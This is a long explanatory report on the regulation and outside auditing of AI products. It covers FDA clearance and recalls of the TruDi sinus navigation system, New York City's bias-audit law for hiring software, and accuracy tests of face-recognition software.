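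For version 3, testers compared the positions TruDi displayed with those from a highly accurate robot and found an error of 0.55 mm. In a simulated procedure, the error was 1.2 mm, within the specification of 2 mm. The testers also checked the software's functions and the device's electrical safety. According to the summary, also republished by Innolitics, clinical data were "not necessary".

A robot is a sensible reference for testing a tracking system, and probably better than a patient, whose anatomy nobody can measure as precisely during surgery. But the robot's measurements cannot show whether TruSeg has labelled an eye correctly. The version 3 summary lists manual editing of the labels and a 3D display of the path among the new features. It contains no mention of AI and no figure for how often the software mislabels a structure or proposes an unsafe path. The FDA may have seen such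 figures, but surgeons cannot get them from the summary.

The company could have published an external validation of TruSeg without running a clinical trial, by comparing the software's labels with experts' markings on existing scans.

A device can be cleared as "substantially equivalent" to an earlier one even if it is less accurate. In simulated use, Acclarent's earlier system had an error of 0.63 mm, compared with 1.1 mm for version 2. The application treated the difference as irrelevant to equivalence, and the Fiagon system had a larger error, 1.79 mm. An error of 1.1 mm may be adequate for sinus surgery, but clearance alone does not tell a buyer whether a device is better or worse than the one it replaces.

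Most AI-enabled devices reach the US market without tests on patients, and their makers can cite predicate devices that had no AI. Alexander Everhart, an expert on device regulation at Washington University in St. Louis, told Reuters that the traditional approach is "not up to the task" for AI. The US health department, which includes the FDA, replied that the agency holds AI devices to the same rigorous standards as any other product.

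### Changes after clearance

A maker needs a new 510(k) if it changes a device in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The maker judges this first, and if it decides that the change is minor, it keeps a record of its reasons on file. The public record doesn't make clear how Acclarent handled the addition of AI. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) concerns a software version in use two years after the AI launch, but it cites the January 2020 clearance, from 20 months before the launch. Either that clearance already covered the AI features, or Acclarent added them without a new one.

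This is more pressing for software that learns from data, because its maker may want to retrain it several times a year. Since 2022, US law has let the FDA approve changes in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*. The maker describes the changes it expects to make, the tests each new version must pass and the risks involved. It can then release any version that stays within the plan without submitting another 510(k). A good plan also sets the pass mark before the maker knows the new version's score.

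TruDi version 3 had no such plan. The FDA cleared it in 28 days through a "Special" 510(k), a quicker route for changes to a maker's own device, according to the database entry *K231862 TruDi® Navigation System V3 (FG-2000-00)*. Biosense Webster, which manufactured TruDi, obtained such a plan for its heart navigation system in February 2026, when the FDA cleared the latest version.

### What adverse-event reports can show

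Once a device is on sale, its manufacturer must tell the FDA about any death or serious injury the device may have contributed to. It must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause such harm if they happened again. The usual deadline is 30 days. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries, while doctors and patients can report voluntarily. The FDA receives more than two million reports a year, according to its *MDR Data Files*. It has published them since 1999 in the MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience) database, whose contents were due to move to a new system in 2026.

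The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns that these reports alone cannot establish how often a problem occurs or what caused it. Many events go unreported, some reports are inaccurate, and nobody may have checked whether the device was at fault. The reports also don't show how often people use a device.

Reuters does not give the number of TruDi operations, so we can't tell whether the rate of reports per operation rose. Reports increased roughly ninefold, from fewer than three a year (eight in three years) to about 25 a year (100 in about four years). If surgeons also performed nine times as many TruDi operations a year in the later period, the rate per operation did not change. That much growth is plausible for a product launched in 2018. Integra presumably knows how many systems and instruments it has sold, and could publish an estimate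 of the number of operations.

The number of reports can also rise without any rise in malfunctions. Several people may report the same event, and a recall notice or a lawsuit can prompt staff to report problems they would once have ignored.

Surgeons had trouble with navigation systems before Acclarent added AI to one. In 2017 the FDA advised them to check accuracy repeatedly during an operation by touching a recognisable landmark with the instrument and comparing its position with the one displayed, according to the American Society of Anesthesiologists (2017). *Adverse Events Associated With Image-Guided Sinus Navigation in Endoscopic Sinus Surgery* (2022) found 1,565 MAUDE reports on sinus navigation systems from 2018 to 2022, including 427 cases of imprecision and 14 leaks of cerebrospinal fluid. Acclarent advertised TruDi in 2021 as the only such system with AI, so most of these reports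 probably concerned devices without it.

As Acclarent described them, the AI features label anatomy and plan routes, while magnetic tracking locates the instrument. If the instrument's icon is in the wrong place, the likely causes are the tracking, the instrument's calibration or the match between patient and scan. An AI error would more likely appear as a mislabelled structure, a missing warning or a bad route. The two kinds of error can combine, however, because TruSeg's warnings depend on the tracking. If the displayed position is 4 mm out, a warning may come too late even if the labels are correct. A surgeon who trusts the warnings may also check landmarks less often.

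Other AI devices raise the same difficulty. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about products on the FDA's list of AI devices, but only about 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming. At least 16 reports said that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed them and concluded that its device had missed only one event. It blamed some of the others on problems with displaying data, and declined to explain fully what had gone wrong in each. Medtronic may well be right, but outsiders cannot check its conclusion from the reports.

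### Three recalls and a lawsuit

A recall can provide better evidence about causes, because the maker has to identify a fault before correcting it. Many recalls end with a repair or a software update instead of a withdrawal. Acclarent has recalled TruDi equipment at least three times because it displayed instruments incorrectly. Details of the first two recalls come from RecallCheck's *TruDi NAV Suction, TDNS090Z, 90 Degree Tip Angle* and RegDataLab (2021), which republish FDA data.

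| Recall began | Equipment | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | Three lots of suction instruments | Calibration error, so the screen showed the tip at the wrong angle |
| November 2021 | 1,543 suction instruments | Calibration error, so the system might not meet its accuracy specification |
| September 2023 | 141 navigation systems, when used with a curette (a scraping tool) | Software showed the tip in the wrong place |

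Calibration errors therefore occurred before and after Acclarent added AI. The November 2021 recall began six weeks after the AI launch, and its notice listed damage to the carotid artery among the possible consequences. Some of the reports Reuters counted as coming after the AI launch may concern these instruments.

The 2023 recall is more awkward for the company. The FDA gave the cause as "Software Design Change" and listed cerebrospinal fluid leaks and damage to the skull base among the possible harms. Acclarent told customers to stop using the curette with TruDi until they had installed a new software version. The record does not mention AI. But adding AI to a product means releasing new software, and an update can introduce an ordinary programming error even if the AI works. A patient injured by such an error would have a good case against the maker, though not on the grounds alleged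 in the lawsuits.

None of the recalls readily explains the two strokes. Both patients were having balloon procedures, and the recalls concerned suction instruments and a curette.

Before suing, Ralph wanted to investigate three possible causes: a mistake by the surgeon, a mistake by the doctor monitoring her nerves during the operation, and a defect in the device, particularly its AI (*In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas*, Walker, 2024). She already had a sworn statement from the surgeon and testimony from the monitoring company, which her lawyer called inconclusive. She asked for Acclarent's testimony and documents, including any reports from the surgeon about the AI misdirecting instruments.

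A trial judge agreed, but the appeals court overruled the order on 7 June 2024, two weeks before the deadline for her claim. It held she had not shown that the benefit of questioning Acclarent before a lawsuit outweighed the burden on the company. Acclarent's lawyer had offered a sworn statement that would name the AI's supplier and address whether the FDA had approved its addition. The ruling did not decide whether TruDi was defective. Ralph could still seek the same evidence after filing suit, but she would have to start an expensive product-liability case without knowing whether the evidence supported it. Reuters later found that some of the material in both lawsuits was under court seal, so even if the parties learn the cause, other surgeons and patients may not.

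### How often AI devices are recalled

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall records up to November 2024 and found 182 recalls affecting 60 of the devices (6.3%). Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of the recalls. A spokesperson for the health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" the numbers.

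About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the proportion for all 510(k) devices. This comparison measures when recalls happen, not how likely a device is to be recalled, and fewer than 4% of the AI devices had a recall in their first year. It may also exaggerate how early AI devices fail, because many of them were new and the researchers could see their early recalls but not those still to come.

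Lee and colleagues also found that devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for company type, period of clearance and medical specialty. They suggest requiring tests on new patients, or granting temporary clearances that lapse unless the maker supplies confirming data.

A newer study suggests the link is weaker. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices until August 2024 and found that 43 had been recalled, half of them within about 15 months. As in the earlier finding, the raw recall rate was higher for devices without a clinical study (7.8%) than for those with one (2.6%). But after adjusting for other features, the estimated chance of recall within a year for a typical radiology device was 4.9%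 without a study and 3.7% with one, with heavily overlapping uncertainty ranges.

Hardware made a bigger difference. Makers recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with equipment and 2.1% of software-only devices. After adjustment, the risk was about 4.5 times as high for devices with equipment (95% credible interval 1.9 to 10.7). Lee and colleagues did not adjust for hardware, so it might explain part of their result. A recall of an "AI device" may also have nothing to do with AI. TruDi's known recalls, for example, include two for badly calibrated instruments.

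Neither study can prove that clinical testing prevents recalls. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of safety, since a careful maker may recall a device to correct a fault that a careless one would miss. A stronger reason to test AI features on independent data is that such tests can find faults before anyone gets hurt.

The FDA would need staff to review more evidence, and it has been losing them. Current and former employees told Reuters that the agency's main unit for assessing AI in medical imaging had about 40 people in early 2025 and then lost about 15 through layoffs and departures. Two former employees said some reviewers' workloads had nearly doubled. By then the agency had authorised at least 1,357 AI devices, double the number at the end of 2022.

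### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems instead of relying on comparison with an earlier product. High-risk systems include those used for certain sensitive purposes, such as hiring. An AI system is also high-risk if it is a product that already needs an outside safety assessment under EU law, or a safety component of such a product. Most medical devices above the lowest risk class need this assessment, so a navigation system with TruSeg would probably count as high-risk.

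The provider of a high-risk system must complete a *conformity assessment* before selling it. This checks the system against the Act's requirements, including those on training data, accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. For a medical device, this assessment is part of the existing one by a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to check products. Providers of most other high-risk systems, including hiring software, can do the assessment themselves.

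The provider must also prepare *technical documentation* covering the system's intended purpose, how it works, the data used to build it and the test results. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy. The maker of TruSeg would therefore have to measure how well TruSeg labels anatomy, regardless of what its predicate could do. The provider doesn't need a new assessment for changes it planned and documented in the original one, much as under an American change control plan.

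The Act does not set a minimum accuracy for a sinus label or a hiring score. It leaves much of the detail to *harmonised standards*, technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. If a provider follows them, its system is legally presumed to meet the requirements they cover. The standards were running late, which was a main reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

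The AI Omnibus, a 2026 law amending the Act, delayed most high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, it delayed them from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

Article 73 of the Act requires providers to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems to national authorities. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) gives the deadlines as two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. These are outer limits, and the provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link with the AI system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It must then investigate, and until it has told the authorities it may not alter the system in a way that could affect later efforts to find the cause, a rule that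 might have helped an American hospital patient in Ralph's position.

Sidhu and colleagues point out that Article 73 leaves out near misses. For medical devices, it covers only breaches of fundamental rights. An injury during sinus surgery would instead fall under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which already applies and has similar reporting deadlines. That regulation also covers incidents that might have led to death or serious injury, so it can apply when a surgeon notices a misplaced icon in time to prevent harm.

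The delay may leave many existing products outside the AI Act's high-risk rules for years. A system already on sale when the rules take effect generally has to comply only if its design changes significantly after that date.

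## Hiring software in New York City: an audit required by law

New York City has required yearly bias audits of hiring software since July 2023, while the EU's rules for such software will not apply until December 2027. The city's Local Law 144 was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024). The auditor compares how a tool treats applicants of different sexes and races, but the law does not require anyone to check whether the tool can pick good employees.

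### What employers must do

The law covers employers and employment agencies that use an *automated employment decision tool* to screen candidates or assess employees for promotion in the city. Such a tool uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The city's rules define that phrase narrowly, as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains. A tool meets the definition only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgement or other evidence.

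Coverage therefore depends on how an employer uses a tool as well as on what the tool does. If two companies buy the same résumé scorer, the law requires an audit from the one that interviews whoever scores highest, but not from the one that gives the score the same weight as experience and references.

An employer that uses a covered tool must hire an independent auditor every year and post a summary of the latest results on its website. According to *Pramana* (2026), it must also tell candidates about the tool ten business days before using it and name the qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses. Candidates can ask for a different process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one unless another law requires it, for example because of a disability.

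Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation that lasts all year could cost up to $547,500. Wright and colleagues point out that the law does not specify whether violations are counted per tool, applicant or job advertisement, which leaves the maximum penalty unclear.

These duties fall on employers because the city has no authority over software developers based elsewhere. Local Law 144 lets an employer keep using a tool with very unequal results, without penalty, as long as it publishes them, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

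### The impact ratio

The main figure in each audit is the *impact ratio*:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the group with the highest rate

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give an example with 100 applicants of each sex.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 | 50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
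| Women | 100 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

US agencies that enforce employment law generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. This *four-fifths rule* is only a rule of thumb, and Local Law 144 does not adopt it or any other pass mark. Employers still watch the 0.8 threshold because a lower ratio could support a lawsuit against them.

Many tools score applicants instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. This can hide large differences among the highest scorers. If 250 of 500 men and 250 of 500 women score above the median, the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the 50 highest scorers, and 40 of them are men, it interviews 8% of the men and 2% of the women, a ratio of 0.25.

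A tool that scored applicants at random would do very well in this audit. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women, it would put about 500 of each above the median. The ratio would fall below 0.8 only if 444 or fewer of one sex scored that high, which has less than a one in a million chance of happening. In a group of 20 people, luck alone would produce a low ratio fairly often. A tool that accurately measured a skill the job needs could have a ratio of 0.7 if one group had had fewer chances to learn that skill. The audit doesn't check whether scores match job performance, because it only compares groups with each other. Raji and colleagues noticed the same gap in audits of hiring tools generally, which concentrate on the four-fifths rule and rarely mention validation.

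The city's rules let an auditor use "test data" when an employer has too few real applicants for a statistically significant result, and 16% of the published audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected used it. Some auditors made up applicants' scores with a random-number function in Python, so the resulting ratios contain no information about the product.

### What the published audits contain

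Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching and found 116 audits, in 44 reports, from July 2023 to November 2024. 53% of the audits included at least one impact ratio below 0.8, always in a comparison that involved race.

The ratios are hard to trust because they could be too high or too low. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and the auditor left those people out of the calculation. If the example in the table had 50 more applicants whose sex was unknown, and all 50 were women whom the tool rejected, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 150, and their impact ratio would drop from 0.80 to 0.53. If the tool selected them all, the ratio would rise to 1.20. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for every audit that gave the necessary numbers, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That is a worst case, since the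 missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

Employers may also pool their data with other users of the same product. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue that seem to share some of the same underlying results. Readers often can't tell how much of an audit's data came from the company that posted it, even though that company may set its own threshold and attract different applicants. Auditors also disagreed about which group to use for comparison, so 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1, which the definition rules out.

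### Silence that may be lawful

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices, as a job seeker might. The students could spend up to 30 minutes on each employer. The study found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, including 14 reports and 12 notices among the 267 employers with job openings in New York City at the time.

The study does not show that about 95% of employers were breaking the law. Some may not have used a covered tool, and others may have decided, rightly or wrongly, that theirs did not "substantially assist" their decisions. Some may have emailed their notices to applicants, which the law allows, and the students could not see those notices because they did not apply for any jobs. Others may have been waiting for an auditor or hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues use the term *null compliance* for this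 situation, in which an outsider who finds nothing cannot tell whether an employer has broken the law. When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. One employer published an audit with a disclaimer that its tool was not covered.

The companies in the sample were mostly ones that hire Cornell University graduates, and the search was done only a few months after the law took effect. But Gerchick and colleagues, who searched later and for longer, found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

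There is some evidence that employers withhold bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in Wright's collection were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below that. Several also had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have stopped using the tool. An employer's lawyers could reasonably advise against posting an audit, since a city fine may cost less than a discrimination suit that cites it.

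### The city's enforcement

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and it has mostly waited for complaints. It received two about hiring tools between July 2023 and June 2025, according to Hoodline (2026). The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, called the enforcement "ineffective" in a December 2025 report.

The Comptroller's staff tested the complaints system by calling the city's 311 hotline. DLA Piper reports that 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer. Two complaints in two years are therefore poor evidence that employers were obeying the law. Applicants would also struggle to know when to complain, since they may not notice that an employer has broken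 the law by staying silent.

The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, the data and the public posting. All 32 companies came from lists of employers known to have published an audit, so neither the department nor the state auditors could have found a company that should have published one and did not.

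In its reply, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and cited its limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another, promising to route complaints properly, consult the city's technology office and monitor whether employers renew their audits each year. According to Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells these audits and so gains from stricter enforcement, the department refused to study why so few people complain, set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or fully investigate the potential violations the state auditors had identified.

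The department now has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, formerly head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani has increased its budget and staff. In autumn 2026 Levine set out a strategy for AI that emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. These changes could matter more than the earlier promises, because the department had refused to look for violations partly for lack of resources. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to make an inventory of their hiring tools before the department contacts them.

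The City Council has been more cautious. Its *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect city employees, and a bill that Hoodline reported in May 2026 would create an office to handle complaints about AI. Neither measure changes what auditors of hiring software must test.

### Testing whether the scores mean anything

Another group of researchers, Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022), asked whether hiring software worked at all. *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* examined Crystal and Humantic AI, which infer a job applicant's personality from a résumé or a LinkedIn profile. Crystal advertised 80% accuracy and Humantic AI between 80% and 100%, but neither explained how it arrived at its figures. Both score people on DiSC, a personality test with four traits: dominance, influence, steadiness and conscientiousness. The company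 behind DiSC advises against using the test to screen job applicants.

Psychologists disagree about whether personality tests can predict job performance. Rhea and colleagues avoided that argument by testing whether the products gave consistent scores. If a score measures personality, it should not change when the applicant saves the same résumé in a different format. A score must be consistent in this way to be valid, though consistency does not prove that it is.

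The researchers recruited 94 graduate students at New York University, who supplied 89 résumés and 92 LinkedIn profiles. They made several versions of each résumé, changing one irrelevant feature at a time, and ran them through the products. For each trait, they calculated a rank correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores agree on the order of the same people. It is 1 if the orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. The researchers took 0.90 as the bare minimum for decisions about individuals and 0.95 as the desirable standard, following the literature on psychological testing.

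The table gives the lowest and highest correlation among the traits each product measures.

| Comparison | Crystal | Humantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| Same résumé in two file formats | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| Same résumé with and without a LinkedIn link | no test | 0.08 to 0.69 |
| Résumé and LinkedIn profile of the same person | 0.23 to 0.53 | −0.31 to 0.30 |
| LinkedIn profile, then again 7 to 10 months later | 0.53 to 0.87 | 0.23 to 0.77 |
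| Same résumé, then again about a month later | 1.00 | 0.96 to 1.00 |

Crystal scored two people about twice as high on steadiness when their résumés were PDFs instead of plain text. It scored two others half as high when theirs were PDFs. The researchers had scored the PDFs four months before the plain text, so a product update might in theory explain the differences, but Crystal had given unchanged résumés identical scores a month apart.

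The comparison between résumés and LinkedIn profiles is more damaging, because both products let an employer rank applicants scored from résumés against applicants scored from LinkedIn profiles. For Humantic AI, the figures come from only the 27 people whose résumés did not mention LinkedIn, a sample so small that the results are consistent with no relationship between the two sets of scores. The changes in scores over several months are easier to excuse, since people edit their profiles, though an employer might expect personality to be more stable than a job description.

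Rhea and colleagues also found a cause for one fault without seeing any code. They suspected that when a résumé contained a LinkedIn link, Humantic AI ignored the résumé and scored the profile. To test this, they submitted documents that were blank except for an email address that had appeared next to such a link in an earlier submission. Humantic AI returned the same personality scores as before, along with names, photos and job histories from LinkedIn. In one case it had attached an applicant's profile to the email address of someone the applicant had listed as a reference.

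The audit covered only students of technical subjects at one university and products from 2020 and 2021. The researchers did not test the "match scores" that employers use to rank candidates or connect any score with a hiring decision. Consistency also doesn't show that a tool can predict job performance. A tool that scored applicants by the last digit of their phone numbers would give the same score for a PDF and a text file and would treat men and women alike, so it could pass both this audit and the city's. Detecting the problem would require comparing scores with how well people later did their jobs. That takes time, and the evidence is always incomplete because an employer never sees how the people it rejected would have performed.

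### Can a narrow audit be widened?

Critics of Local Law 144 object first that employers pay their own auditors. The law requires an auditor with no financial stake in the employer or the outcome, but the employer chooses the auditor, pays it and decides whether to hire it again the next year. That makes the auditor a second party, even if the law treats it as independent. Gerchick and colleagues describe one firm that announces whether a tool has "passed", and they found no published audit in which that firm had failed one. The firm may be lenient, or its clients may not publish failed audits.

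Employers and their auditors also usually cannot examine the model or its training data, because most employers lease their tools and the vendor holds both. Rhea and colleagues were a week into their study when Humantic AI worked out what they were doing and offered to collaborate. The researchers declined in order to stay neutral, though collaborating might have let them examine the model and its data. They also could not rule out that the company changed the product once it knew about the audit.

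Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the city's rules also lack standards, leaving auditors to decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The auditors Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) report in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* that they encountered problems with the law's metrics and the reliability of its data while building software to automate these audits for their company, Eticas.

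Defenders reply that a narrow audit is at least possible. An auditor can calculate an impact ratio from a list of applicants, their sex and race, and the tool's decisions, without seeing the model. Wright and colleagues criticize the law but think it has begun to build the capacity for something better by creating a market for auditors and making employers measure what their tools do. One employer told them it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. Nobody knows whether its applicants are better off, because employers don't have to audit human recruiters.

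Most proposals for widening the law would make bias audits more complete. Gerchick and colleagues want all audits to cover more groups and be collected in a public repository. Wright and colleagues would cover any tool that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer says it uses the result, which would remove much of the ambiguity about what an employer's silence means. They also suggest a minimum impact ratio. None of these changes would identify a tool that scores people at random, and a minimum ratio would favour such a tool over a useful one with a ratio of 0.75.

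A law could also require consistency tests, and cost is not much of an obstacle. Rhea and colleagues spent about $3,000 on subscriptions, though their labour would have cost far more. An auditor working for an employer could avoid the subscription fees by using the employer's account. Requiring validation of scores against job performance would cost more, but it would test whether the scores predict performance, as vendors claim.

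Connecticut's 2026 law, which takes effect in October 2027, borrows from New York's but requires employers only to tell people about a tool and the data it uses, not to audit it, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing in discrimination cases, which gives employers some reason to test for bias but still no reason to check whether the tool works.

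## Face recognition sold to police and shops: tests by outsiders

In 2017, researchers tested face-analysis software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii. They did not need the companies' cooperation because the software was available online, whereas New York's hiring audits depend on employers to commission and publish them. The researchers submitted photographs for which they knew the right answers, then published the results and named the companies.

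Face *classification* software estimates a trait such as a person's sex. *Verification* checks whether two photographs show the same person, as a phone does when it unlocks. *Identification* searches a gallery of many people for a match to a new photograph, called the probe. Police and shops mostly use identification, but the best-known audit tested classification.

### Gender Shades and the retest

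For *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of six skin types, which the researchers grouped into lighter and darker. In two existing sets of test photographs, 80% and 86% of the people were lighter-skinned. The researchers ran the portraits through three products that label a face as male or female. The table gives the percentage of wrong labels.

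| Product | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ (Megvii) | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

A buyer who saw only the first column might have thought Microsoft's product worked well enough for everyone. None of the companies reported accuracy on existing benchmarks in their documentation, and Megvii's terms of use disclaimed any warranty of accuracy, so there was no published figure to check against the audit's results.

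The African portraits tended to be of lower quality than the European ones, which could have explained the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore analysed the South African portraits separately, because those photographs were consistent and the members' skin types varied most. Microsoft's product made no errors there on men or lighter-skinned women, but mislabelled 23.8% of darker-skinned women. The errors may come from face shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the training data and correlated with skin colour, rather than from skin colour itself.

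The researchers sent the companies their results in December 2017, without naming them in the paper, and published the names in February 2018. Buolamwini and Raji (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test that August and added two companies that the first study had not named, Amazon and Kairos. These are the error rates for darker-skinned women:

| Product | In the first study? | May 2017 | August 2018 |
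|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | no test | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | no test | 31.4% |

This is weaker evidence than it looks that naming a company makes it fix its product, because nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so their rate of improvement is unknown. The named companies' response is better evidence. All three released new versions within 190 days of receiving the results, the biggest gains were for the group with the worst results, and both IBM and Microsoft mentioned Gender Shades when they announced their updates. Megvii, the third company, said much less in public but improved more than IBM.

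When IBM repeated the test, it got an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, compared with the researchers' 17%. IBM counted only answers the software gave with more than 99% confidence, while the researchers counted every answer.

A fix for one task also may not work for another. In December 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, published tests of 189 face-recognition algorithms. In verification, many wrongly matched two Asian or African American people 10 to 100 times as often as two white people. But NIST found that some algorithms had no such gap when they searched 1.6 million FBI mugshots, and that those with the smallest gaps were among the most accurate. The study did not include Amazon's software because Amazon had not submitted it.

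### Amazon and the right threshold

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had already tested Amazon's software on identification. In July 2018, in a test that cost $12.33, it used Rekognition, which Amazon was selling to police, to compare all 535 members of Congress with 25,000 publicly available arrest photographs. Rekognition matched 28 members to somebody else's mugshot. Nearly 40% of the false matches were people of colour, who made up about 20% of Congress.

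Those 28 errors came from more than 13 million comparisons between a politician and a mugshot, or about two errors per million. Even at that low rate, the software wrongly matched about one politician in 19, because it compared each one with 25,000 mugshots.

Amazon objected that the ACLU had left the confidence threshold at its default of 80%. It said 80% was fine for recognising hot dogs or chairs, but recommended 95% for police work and later raised that to 99%. It ran its own comparison of members of Congress with 850,000 faces at 99% and reported no false matches.

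Amazon was right that the threshold matters, though it did not say in its reply how many true matches a stricter setting would miss. But Amazon had chosen the default, and police could use any setting. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, the best-known police customer, told the news site Gizmodo in 2019 that it did not set a threshold at all. The ACLU's test was therefore a fair test of the product as sold, though it did not show how well the product could perform at its best.

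The word "confidence" is also confusing. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) warns against reading a similarity score as the probability of a match. A 99% confidence threshold therefore does not mean that 1% of matches are wrong.

In June 2020, during the protests after a police officer killed George Floyd, IBM left the face-recognition market, Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until Congress regulated the technology. Companies had responded to two years of published error rates by updating their software, but none had withdrawn it. Police could still buy from dozens of other suppliers, and Gender Shades and the ACLU had not tested most of them.

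### How accurate the software is now

The best algorithms are now far better than those tested from 2017 to 2019. NIST tests new ones continually, free of charge, on photographs it keeps secret. It reports a *miss rate*, the share of searches for someone in the gallery that fail to find them, and a *false positive rate*, the share of searches for someone not in the gallery that still return a match. These are the complements of sensitivity and specificity, respectively.

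In 2023 an algorithm from the French company Idemia correctly matched 99.88% of faces in a test with 12 million mugshots, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) reports that it leads that test again and has cut its errors in matching visa photographs to border photographs by more than 40% since its 2025 entry. Ordinary products also do well. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* describes an algorithm that ranked 112th out of more than 350 in a verification test but missed only about 1% of genuine pairs of border photographs, at a setting that allowed one false match per million comparisons.

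Face recognition has little left to gain on easy photographs. In the talk *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition*, Klare (2025), an executive of the face-recognition company ROC, shows that verification accuracy on mugshots had hardly changed in three years, while errors on faces turned more than 45 degrees from the camera had fallen more than threefold. Klare asks whether some of the remaining mugshot errors are mislabelled photographs.

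Faces are harder to recognise in surveillance video. *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) compares the best algorithms of 2015 and 2024 on the same footage. Each row of the table gives the share of people the best algorithm missed at a fixed total number of false positives.

| Setting | People in gallery | Minutes of video | False positives | Missed, 2015 | Missed, 2024 |
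|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boarding gate | 48,000 | 18 | 1 | 9% | 0% |
| Concourse | 48,000 | 2,883 | 10 | 35% | 5% |
| Sports arena | 480 | 7,995 | 200 | 24% | 3% |
| Television footage of celebrities | 935 | 699 | 100 | 62% | 20% |

The progress is large, but the arena figure still comes with three false positives for every two hours of video, with a gallery of only 480 people. NIST ran these video tests twice, nine years apart. Klare wants NIST to add them to its continuing programme, which would help buyers who plan to monitor a shop or a station.

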